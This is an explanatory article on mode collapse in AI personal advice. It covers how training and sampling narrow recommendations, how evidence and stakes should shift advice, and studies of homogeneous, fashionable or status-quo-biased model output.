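# Mode collapse in personal advice from AI and the loss of rare but valid options

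## What does mode collapse mean for someone asking for advice?

Mode collapse is a fault in generative AI models, which produce text or images. A collapsed model's output concentrates on one or a few possibilities even when a wider range of answers would be good. The mode of a distribution is its most probable value, and a collapsed model returns the mode, or something close to it, nearly every time. In personal advice, the worry is that training pushes a model toward the answer that suits most people, so someone who would do better with an unusual option never hears of it.

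Suppose an eighteen-year-old with good marks in mathematics asks an AI model what to study. The model could reasonably suggest computer science, mechanical engineering, economics or an apprenticeship with an electrician, and each answer has some probability. If a thousand such students ask, and 500 get computer science and 50 get the apprenticeship, some students still hear about each option. But if 970 get computer science and only one gets the apprenticeship, some of the other 999 have probably missed out, though the question alone doesn't show which ones.

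### How many people ask

Questions like the student's are a small share of chatbot traffic, but the traffic is large. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of 3 December 2026 that cites Bloomberg.

The closest count of requests for personal advice comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, which was filtered for unique users, leaving about 639,000. A classifier then selected conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do ("Should I…?"), excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations qualified, or 6%. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Claude's users are not a cross-section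 of the population and the classifier makes mistakes, so applying the 6% to ChatGPT would be guesswork. Still, if only one ChatGPT user in a hundred asked one such question a week, they would ask twelve million questions weekly.

OpenAI's categories cover more than personal advice. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use, and that "practical guidance" was one of three topics that together made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classes 49% of messages as "asking". But OpenAI (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions, which includes questions about capital cities as well as divorce. The 49% is therefore much too high as an estimate of how many messages seek advice.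 Asking was still the largest category outside work in the data for OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that health was the most common topic on phones in every month and at every hour, and that users sought advice as well as information. More than half of adults in the United States and Britain have asked generative AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026).

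### From text prediction to a recommendation

Developers begin with a base model, which only predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts those probabilities to fit a huge body of writing. If people online answer students like this one with "engineering" thirty times as often as with "learn a trade", a well-fitted base model will give the two answers in roughly that ratio.

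A base model makes a poor adviser, since it may continue a question with more questions. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the two main routes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model to the judgements and then trains the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant's probabilities directly from the pairs of answers. Both use a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference model where tuning started, and a larger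 weight β makes the penalty stronger. As a side effect, Song notes, such objectives tend to concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred responses, partly because of their mathematics.

The trained model still produces a set of probabilities, and the software draws an answer from them using a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favour the mode, whose probability approaches one as T approaches zero. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. The table applies this rule to invented figures for the student's question, for a model with well-spread answers and for a collapsed one.

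| Answer | Spread, T = 1 | Spread, T = 0.5 | Spread, T = 2 | Collapsed, T = 1 | Collapsed, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 68.5% | 37.9% | 97% | 78.6% |
| Mechanical engineering | 30% | 24.7% | 29.4% | 2% | 11.3% |
| Economics | 15% | 6.2% | 20.8% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Apprenticeship | 5% | 0.7% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

So a low temperature can make a model look collapsed when it isn't, and raising the temperature only partly fixes a collapsed model. The table also makes this fix look better than it is, because it applies the temperature to whole recommendations. Real software applies it to every token, so a setting high enough to bring back the apprenticeship also produces wrong words and broken sentences.

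### Where the term comes from

Before chatbots, researchers used the term "mode collapse" for a problem in generative adversarial networks. In these image models, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, while another learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes a generator that maps many different random inputs to the same output. Goodfellow writes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In a partial collapse, the pictures differ but show the same dog from several sides. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the real data have many peaks, called modes, and that the generator produces samples from only a few of them.

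For images, the training data provides a standard for judging mode collapse. Advice has no equally convenient standard, because a base model's training text records what people recommend, which may differ a good deal from what would be good for the people asking. This is why the definition at the top refers to the range of good answers.

The term came into use for language models with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model heavily favored 97. The post's original title wrongly attributed this to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI disclosed it had trained the model with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning, and had used RLHF for the successor, text-davinci-003. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does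 not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003 and found no preference for 97. It also found that the base model's answers varied the least on some prompts.

The reply tested a handful of prompts, nearly all of them about random numbers, so it settles little about advice. One objection in the comments beneath it matters more here. The reply measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the next token, and a commenter pointed out that this can look healthy while every story still ends in a wedding party. Advice has the same problem. A model can word its reply to the student in a hundred ways and recommend computer science in all of them, so a useful test has to compare recommendations and not phrasing. (Model collapse, with an "l", is something else: the decay of models whose training data other models wrote.)

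### Three ways for an unusual answer to go missing

People use "mode collapse" for at least three faults, which need different tests and probably different remedies.

The student's case is an example of default collapse, in which the user gives no guiding information and everyone who asks gets the same answer. The 97s are another example. How much harm this does depends on what happens next. A student who writes back "I can't stand desks" may get a better suggestion if the model responds to that.

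If a user asks for a list instead, what matters is coverage, the share of valid options that appear at least once in a list or a set of samples. An option with a 5% chance on each independent draw has about a 26% chance of appearing in six draws. At 0.1%, the chance is 0.6%, and asking again hardly helps. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) measured something close to coverage in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They sorted replies to people's problems by approach, such as supporting the person, challenging them constructively or giving neutral practical help, and drew six replies per problem from Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. When the human reply was supportive, at least one of the six took the same approach in 97.2% of cases. When the human reply was a challenge, the figure was 7.9%. Giving the model a hint about the approach, drawn from the human reply, roughly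 tripled coverage of challenges. This suggests the model could produce at least some of the missing replies, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them.

The remaining fault is poor steerability, where the answer stays the same even when the user supplies the facts. For advice, this is perhaps the most serious fault. Kumar and colleagues also compared three leading models from late 2025 with human advisers on 1,280 situations from Reddit. The human advisers changed their approach with the situation, and 46.2% of their replies were classed as supportive, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% for the models. A language model graded the replies, and using other graders changed the size of the gap but not its direction. However, these categories describe the manner of a reply, and a consistently gentle adviser could still recommend quite different things to different people.

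In the financial study that MIT Sloan reports, Taha Choukhmane and colleagues gave two AI models prompts written by 1,000 participants and simulated the lives of people who followed the advice. The advice was sensible on the whole, but it adjusted spending poorly after a shock to income, which ought to change a budget. Yet changing "I am a man" to "I am a woman" in an otherwise identical prompt lowered the share of stocks that the models recommended. The researchers leave open whether this was a reasonable guess about circumstances or a bias from the training data. Advice needs to change in response to relevant facts, not merely vary from one person to the next.

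A model can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose a model recommends computer science by default but switches as soon as the student mentions a love of workshops. It has a collapsed default but good steerability, so few users would suffer from the collapse. Another model might give everyone the same ten suggestions, including an apprenticeship, and leave each reader to work out which applies. A model that picked careers at random would show no collapse, but its advice would be useless.

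### What counts as a rare but valid option

A rare but valid option is a course of action that few people should take or few sources recommend, but that is permissible, feasible and best for some users. It must be possible to identify those users from facts available before the outcome is known. Rarity alone doesn't make an option good, since most courses of action that nobody recommends are bad.

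A trade apprenticeship is a rare but valid option for a student with high marks. Teachers and websites seldom suggest it to such students, but it is legal and usually within reach. Some of these students like working with their hands, dislike classrooms and would rather earn at nineteen than borrow. It may well be the best choice for them, and they could explain why in two sentences if anyone asked. This doesn't mean a model should recommend it to many students with high marks.

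An unproven cancer remedy is just as rare in sound sources, but it isn't a valid option. It might be legal and cheap, and a patient may recover after taking it, but no known fact identifies in advance who would do better on it than on standard treatment. This judgment applies to treating oneself with the remedy, not to the substance itself. Enrolling in a clinical trial of an unproven drug can be a valid option for patients who have run out of standard treatments, because that fact identifies them in advance and the trial provides oversight that self-treatment lacks.

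Whether an option is valid also depends on whether the user can afford it. A year at a private conservatory may suit some gifted players, but not one with no savings. A scholarship would change that, so an adviser has reason to ask about money before dropping the idea. Common recommendations can be infeasible too. Anthropic reports that Claude recommends human guidance in high-stakes conversations about health, law or debt, but some users had told Claude that they turned to AI precisely because they could not reach or pay for a professional. Any advice that helps those users has to come from less common options.

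## When is the most common recommendation the right one?

An adviser who knows nothing about the person asking and can name only one option does best by naming the one that suits the most people. Suppose option A suits 60% of the people who ask a certain question, B suits 30% and C suits 10%. For the student with good marks in mathematics, A might be a computing degree, B an engineering degree and C an apprenticeship. These percentages measure how many of the people asking each option would suit, not how often websites recommend it.

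Suppose A is right for 60% of people, B for 30% and C for 10%. If the adviser names them with probabilities a, b and c, the chance of a suitable answer is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c. This is a weighted average of the three shares, so it can't exceed 60%, and the adviser reaches 60% only by always naming A. Naming each option in proportion to its share gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%, though it may sound fairer. Among a thousand people, the adviser who always names A gives 600 a suitable answer and the proportional adviser gives 460. The proportional adviser helps 90 B people and 10 C people whom the first adviser would have misdirected, but misdirects 240 A people.

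So a model that gives every anonymous user the same answer isn't necessarily wrong. But the argument assumes that the model can't learn anything about the user or offer a second option, and that every unsuitable recommendation is equally bad. In many real conversations, at least one of these assumptions is false.

### What standard advice achieves

Standard advice can do a lot of good when most people don't already follow it. The best evidence is *AI Financial Advice* by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), the full paper behind MIT Sloan's summary. In the study, 1,000 American adults each wrote three prompts: a description of their finances, a request for advice on spending and a request for advice on investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22. For each year of each life, they drew a prompt by someone of similar age, income and employment, replaced its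 figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into dollar amounts. The simulation then added changes in pay, job losses and market returns before the next year began.

The researchers compared the results with what respondents said they did, and with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending and risk over a lifetime. A third of respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Only 6% of respondents mentioned needing readily available cash, but 84% of the replies did, usually by suggesting an emergency fund.

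The advice was weaker when the right answer depended on what had just happened to the person. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and the model's advice cut their spending by about as much, even when they had enough savings to cover some of the loss. In the theory, spending barely falls. The model's advice also often matched rules of thumb. 31% of its saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of its retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of assets, a popular rule among financial advisers. It recommended so much saving that the theory could explain it only by assuming people valued next year's spending above this year's. It also advised people where to put new savings but seldom told them to rebalance what they already held, so their portfolios drifted with the market.

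Missing information doesn't fully explain these failures. Adding the person's finances to the prompt left the cuts after job loss nearly unchanged. A structured prompt, which also asked for professional life cycle planning, made the cuts smaller and reduced reliance on rules of thumb but didn't fix the rebalancing. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

The wording of the prompts mattered too. Advice based on prompts from people who had never used AI for financial guidance led to 5.7% less wealth at 60 than advice based on prompts from those who had.

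Choukhmane and colleagues measured the effect of following the advice every year, which few people are likely to do. A single round of advice would raise stock ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Still, an emergency fund and a diversified investment suit so many people that recommending them by default probably helps far more users than it harms, but the default is a problem when a user's circumstances call for something else.

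### How much evidence should change the answer?

Suppose the student adds that she hates classrooms and spends her weekends repairing engines. If half of C people would mention such facts, compared with 5% of A and B people, then a C person is ten times as likely to mention them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each group's starting share by this relative likelihood, which gives weights of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C. Rescaled to add up to 100%, C's share is 53%, so C is now the best single recommendation.

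Now suppose a model starts from exaggerated shares, as it might after preference tuning. Squaring the shares and rescaling them, which is the same arithmetic as a temperature of 0.5, gives A 78% and C only 2%. Taking the same facts into account then leaves A well ahead.

| Starting point | A | B | C | Chance that C appears in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares, no facts | 60% | 30% | 10% | 65% |
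| True shares, with the facts | 32% | 16% | 53% | 99.9% |
| Squared shares, no facts | 78% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Squared shares, with the facts | 65% | 16% | 18% | 87% |

Without any facts, the two models would give the same single recommendation, and it would be defensible. They differ in how much a user must say to change it. With the true shares, C overtakes A once the facts are more than six times as likely to come from a C person as from an A person, but with the squared shares they must be more than 36 times as likely. This student's two sentences about engines and classrooms should have been enough, but the model with the squared shares requires another, independent fact of about the same weight. Many users will stop before giving one, especially if they don't know that C exists.

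The damage depends on whether the sharpening happens before or after the model takes the evidence into account. If a model first updates correctly and then squares its probabilities, C rises to 69%, and the model is more likely to recommend it to the student. A low temperature has this effect when applied to whole recommendations. Language models don't store starting shares and evidence separately, so only tests can show whether training has exaggerated the usual answer to a question or whichever answer leads after the model has read the facts.

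In one such test, from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended one of three flights to a simulated user over five rounds and saw the user's actual choice after each round. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly went from 58% correct after one round to 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and most of the other models improved little after the first round. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe models falling back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. That resembles the squared shares, though a model that reasons badly about numbers could produce the same scores. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1 Mini, so the scores are weak evidence about today's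 best models.

To remedy this, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the exact program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds, and its final accuracy rose to 76%. Fine-tuning on the user's true choices raised it to only 61%. The model apparently learned from the program's guesses how far to trust limited evidence, which correct answers don't show. A follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), found that when the model trained on guesses disagreed with the program, it tended to favor the program's second choice over its last. The model trained on correct answers did so less. Both models, however, put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did.

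### When is it worth asking?

An adviser can ask questions instead of waiting for the student to mention engines. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule from decision theory, which is to ask a question if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the burden on the user of answering it. Using the rule requires an estimate of how likely each answer is and what the adviser would recommend after hearing it.

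In the example, the adviser could ask whether the student hates classrooms and likes repairing things. Among a thousand people, 95 would say yes: 50 C people, 30 A people and 15 B people. Recommending C to those 95 and A to everyone else would give 620 people a suitable answer instead of 600. That is an average gain of only two percentage points, so an adviser who counts only average fit would skip the question if it were even slightly tiresome to answer. But for C people, the chance of a suitable answer would rise from zero to 50%. The same adviser would first ask a question that cleanly separated B people from the rest, because it would add 30 points.

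With the squared shares, the classroom question appears worthless, because even a yes would leave A in the lead and the recommendation unchanged. Exaggerated starting shares therefore lead the model both to give too little weight to the facts it receives and to underestimate the value of asking for more.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the models supplied the probabilities, so any exaggeration in them would carry over into the rule's results.

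For personal advice, the harder problem may be knowing what to ask about. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Leqi (2026) wrote 30 requests for advice and marked the missing facts that could make a recommendation unsafe, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon. They then gave models a checklist of things they might not know about a person, including health, dependents, past attempts and feelings. With the checklist, Claude Sonnet 4 raised 5.80 relevant unknowns per reply, up from 2.55. After one round of answers to its questions, the usefulness of its advice rose from 3.24 to 3.51 on a five-point scale. Without the checklist, usefulness fell from 3.22 to 3.12, so asking helped only when the questions were good. The people were invented and other language models did the grading, so the small differences in usefulness are less certain than the large increase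 in unknowns raised.

*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, found that answering them can also make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems. If the student answers three questions and still gets A, she may trust A more than she should.

### Several options at once

A list can include C even without any facts about the user. Naming A and B covers 90% of people, and adding C covers everyone. But the options on the list have to differ, and ten independent samples may all be versions of A, especially if the model starts from the squared shares.

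A longer list can include several options from the same category, since A, B and C may each have many members. There are hundreds of computing degrees, and the adviser can't tell which one the student would like. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) show that the best list depends on how many of its items the user will actually use. If the student could benefit from every item, every slot should go to A, the category with the highest expected value. But she will take only one degree or apprenticeship, so the list is only as useful as its best item, and a seventh computing degree adds little to the first six.

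How varied the list should be depends on how much quality differs within a category. Under one common assumption (an exponential distribution), the best ten-item list has six A items, three B and one C, in line with their shares. If quality is spread evenly up to a maximum, a few A items are enough to include a good one, and the best list has five, three and two. If a few items are far better than the rest, it is worth searching further within A, and in one such case the ideal proportions for a long list exactly match the squares of the shares. So a list dominated by A isn't always a mistake, but it needs a justification such as this kind of variation in quality.

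### When the stakes are unequal

So far we have treated every misfit as equally harmful. In medicine some are clearly worse than others, and doctors have a formula that accounts for the difference. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The threshold is 50% when B and H are equal, and just under 5% when B is twenty times H.

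*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold for treatment. Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy.

The same reasoning applies to what an adviser mentions. Someone who asks how to patch things up with a partner may be in danger at home. A line about a domestic violence helpline takes most readers a few seconds to read and could matter a great deal to a few. If mentioning C would help a C person twenty times as much as it would bother anyone else, C is worth mentioning at its true share of 10%, but a model applying the same rule to its squared share of 2% would leave it out.

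High stakes can also count against a rare option. Suppose C means putting one's savings into a friend's new business, and a bad fit does three times as much harm as a good fit does good. The adviser should then recommend C only if it is at least 75% likely to fit. If the facts have raised that chance to 53%, the adviser shouldn't recommend C, even though it is now the most likely fit. The adviser could still explain what would have to be true for C to make sense, since describing an option carries less risk than urging someone to take it.

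When diagnosing a patient, doctors usually name the most likely disease and list alternatives to rule out. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested models in this format on 40 rare conditions. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each put the right disease first in 36 cases, so these models can reach a rare answer when the evidence for it is strong. When Claude's first choice was wrong, its five alternatives sometimes included the right disease. But every case in that comparison was a rare disease, so the scores don't measure how often the models would suggest a rare disease to a patient with a common one.

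## Do AI models recommend the same things to everyone?

Researchers can test this by asking several models the same question many times and comparing the replies within and across models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did so on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 real messages to a chatbot that had many possible good answers. Only some of these resemble requests for advice. About 58% asked for creative writing, 24% for help with developing a skill and 15% for ideas, and a message could belong to several categories.

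### One question, fifty answers

Jiang and colleagues put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and described the results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. One model's 50 answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

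Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from competing companies in China and the United States, reached 0.81. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced exactly the same one, beginning "Empower Your Journey". Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each query and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answer.

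Someone who distrusts one chatbot's advice can ask another. If both models default to the same advice, their agreement is very little evidence that it is good, though it may feel like confirmation.

The main test's "top-p" setting of 0.9 probably made the answers more alike. At that setting, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If the same rule were applied to whole recommendations in the student's example, the well-spread model would never recommend the apprenticeship, because computer science, mechanical engineering and economics already add up to 95%. Jiang and colleagues also tried another rule, min-p, at a temperature of 2. This produced fewer near-duplicates, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

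### How alike is too alike?

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Answers to different queries don't share a topic, so almost any two answers to the same query will score higher, whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues describe the scores for different queries as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original study's data to make a stricter comparison. They paired answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues found 61%, which is two to three times as high. The repetition is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison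 with unrelated queries suggests.

Embedding similarity may be a poor measure of whether two replies give the same advice. A reply that recommends studying computer science and one that recommends an apprenticeship would share much of their vocabulary, since both would discuss marks, mathematics, jobs and pay. An embedding model might score them as similar even though the recommendations are very different. It could also give a lower similarity score to two replies that recommend the same degree for different reasons.

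Counting ideas avoids some of these problems. For the request "Write a metaphor about time", Jiang and colleagues reported two visible groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, with sculptors and pickpockets both more common than weavers. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. One comparison was very common and many others were rare, which is close to the pattern the student's example assumes.

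The effective number of options summarizes such a pattern as the number of equally common options that would give the same variety. If each option has a share p, it equals exp(−Σ p ln p). For the student's question at temperature 1, the effective number is 3.1 for the well-spread model and 1.2 for the collapsed model, though both have the same four possible answers. For the 750 metaphor answers, it is 6.2. But 132 of those answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9, and 85% used the river.

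If five chatbots each had an 85% chance of choosing a river metaphor, someone who asked each of them for one metaphor would have a 44% chance of getting five river metaphors. Asking for several ideas might turn up a rare one sooner than asking another company's model.

It's still unclear how much of this is specific to AI. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of the crowdworkers' submissions. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

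### Answers that divide people

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models, whose scores guide RLHF, agree with people about answers of similar quality. They collected 31,250 human judgments on answers to 50 of the queries. For each query, 25 people rated each of 15 answers on a five-point scale, and 25 people compared the two answers in each of ten pairs. The people comparing pairs often disagreed about which answer was better.

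The researchers then compared these judgments with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. The scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed most.

Some of this drop is statistical, because any imperfect score correlates less with human ratings when those ratings are close together. Answers that raters disagree about also tend to have middling average ratings, which narrows the range further. The result does suggest that when people find two answers about equally good, a reward model's preference between them is a poor guide to what people want, and training may still reinforce that preference. It doesn't show that reward models penalize unusual answers.

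### What to study, what to found and where to invest

The most direct evidence on advice itself comes from *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for ranked lists of five recommendations. The 100 prompts covered investments, fields of study, careers and startups, with five questions on each topic and each question worded five ways. The prompts didn't describe the person asking.

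AI appeared in 75% of the lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.23, so it was usually the top recommendation. Nearly every list of fields to study or businesses to found included it, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists. The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% to 86% across models.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. AI may well be a good field for many students. The prompts also asked for the "top", "best" or "most promising" options at the moment, and the researchers cite other work in which such wording led models to recommend AI more often. Someone who asks what to study isn't necessarily asking what is most promising right now. The test ran at temperature zero, so it shows each model's default list but not how often an ordinary user would get a different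 one.

The lists had no standard to be checked against, so Trabelsi and colleagues also had the models estimate salaries. They used American government records for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, state, industry, year and level. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. The researchers then swapped only the titles in 495 pairs of jobs. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the actual difference in the records was 2.7%.

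All 11 models overestimated pay for AI jobs more than for other jobs, so a student who checked one model's figures against another's could easily miss the error. However, the records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for similar work in the area, rather than what the employer paid. If AI specialists earn more than other people with the same occupation code, the records would understate the difference.

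In another test, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates college programs had awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programs by 28% relative to similar computing programs. A student could therefore overestimate both the pay and the popularity of the field at the top of the list.

### Fashionable strategies and existing plans

AI models favor a similarly narrow set of options in business advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven models seven dilemmas that managers face, each with two possible answers. Almost all the models tended to favor using technology to help staff rather than replace them, distinctive products over low prices, and long-term over short-term results. Only one dilemma really divided the models, whether to explore new markets or get more out of the existing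 business. The researchers use "trendslop" to mean advice that follows management fashion.

News coverage made the comparison sound larger than it was. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, cited seven models and 15,000 simulations. But the comparison across models used 50 runs per model and dilemma, or 2,450 answers, and two of the seven "models" were ChatGPT and GPT-5 accessed through its programming interface. The two experiments with more than 15,000 trials used only ChatGPT.

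Romasanta and colleagues consider an adviser neutral if it recommends each of the two options half the time. This standard is questionable because an adviser who knows nothing about a firm does best by always recommending the option that suits most firms.

One of the two ChatGPT experiments gives stronger evidence because it described different firms, from a technology startup to a traditional construction company. These descriptions changed the share of favored answers by only 11% on average, and sometimes raised it. Some of those firms presumably needed the other answer, since companies such as Walmart and Costco grew very large by selling at low prices.

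The other experiment varied the prompt. Asking for pros and cons, promising a reward and making other changes shifted the answers on staff and products by less than 2%. On the remaining five dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options lowered the share of favored answers by 19%. Some of what looks like a firm preference may therefore come from the order of the options. Forcing a choice also affected the results, since ChatGPT often recommended doing both when the researchers allowed it. But "do both" can also become a default, so it isn't necessarily more personal advice.

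The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that models giving climate-related advice favored whatever was already in place. Researchers tested 11 models on more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and public policy. At least six models answered each query, for nearly 55,000 prompts in total. The effect was clearest for policy, where the models recommended going ahead with a plan 70% of the time if it was already in place, compared with 34% if it was new.

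Some of that gap may be reasonable, since abandoning a policy has downsides and its existence is weak evidence that someone once thought it through. But a model that recommends existing plans twice as often will tend to leave people where they are, which could be wrong for someone asking whether to change careers or leave a partner. The study didn't test such questions.

The results for cars are harder to explain by a simple preference for the majority. The models recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people were already buying them. Most new cars sold in Norway are electric, so a model that exaggerated the local majority would recommend them there more often than people buy them. The recommendations seem to be partly based on something else, perhaps older sales or sales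 in countries where petrol cars still dominate.

The studies seem to contradict each other because they used different kinds of questions. Models recommend AI careers and distinctive products but are slow to recommend electric cars and new policies. Asking for the most promising field encourages a fashionable answer, while asking about an existing plan gives the model a status quo to favor. "The most common answer" can mean what people most often write about, what they most often do, or what the user is already doing, and these can differ.

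### Why different lists can offer the same options

A chatbot can draw its recommendations from a small pool of options and still rarely give two people the same list, so friends who compare their lists may think the advice is more varied than it is. Suppose a model only ever recommends eight courses of study and gives each student five of them, chosen at random and in random order. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720 possible lists, so two students have a 1 in 6,720 chance of getting identical lists. But on average they would share about three of the five courses, and neither would be recommended anything outside the eight.

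| Options in the pool | Chance of an identical list | Chance of the same five in any order | Average number of shared options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 120 | Certain | 5 |
| 8 | 1 in 6,720 | 1 in 56 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 1 in 95,040 | 1 in 792 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 75 million | 0.25 |

Real models favor some options over others, so their lists would match and overlap more often than those in the table. Even so, a test that looked only for identical lists would find hardly any repetition with a pool of eight options, and differences in wording would hide even more. A better test would ignore the order of the options and count how many new ones appear with each additional reply. If 200 students have been recommended only eight different courses in total, and the last 150 replies added none, the pool is probably narrow.

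The count also depends on how finely the researchers divide the options. Trabelsi and colleagues recorded only whether a list contained anything with an explicit AI term, so a master's degree in machine learning and a short course on AI ethics would count as the same thing. The two are nearly the same for a student who can't stand desk work, but the difference may be what matters most to one who has already decided to work in AI.

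### A growing range of claims

The evidence on factual answers is more encouraging. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. They asked about each topic in 200 ways and used another model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of claims with the formula used above for the metaphors.

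Such numbers are hard to compare because a small sample misses many rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was, mainly from the number of claims that appeared only once. If many claims have appeared only once, further sampling would probably turn up new ones. The researchers then trimmed the models' samples to the same level of completeness.

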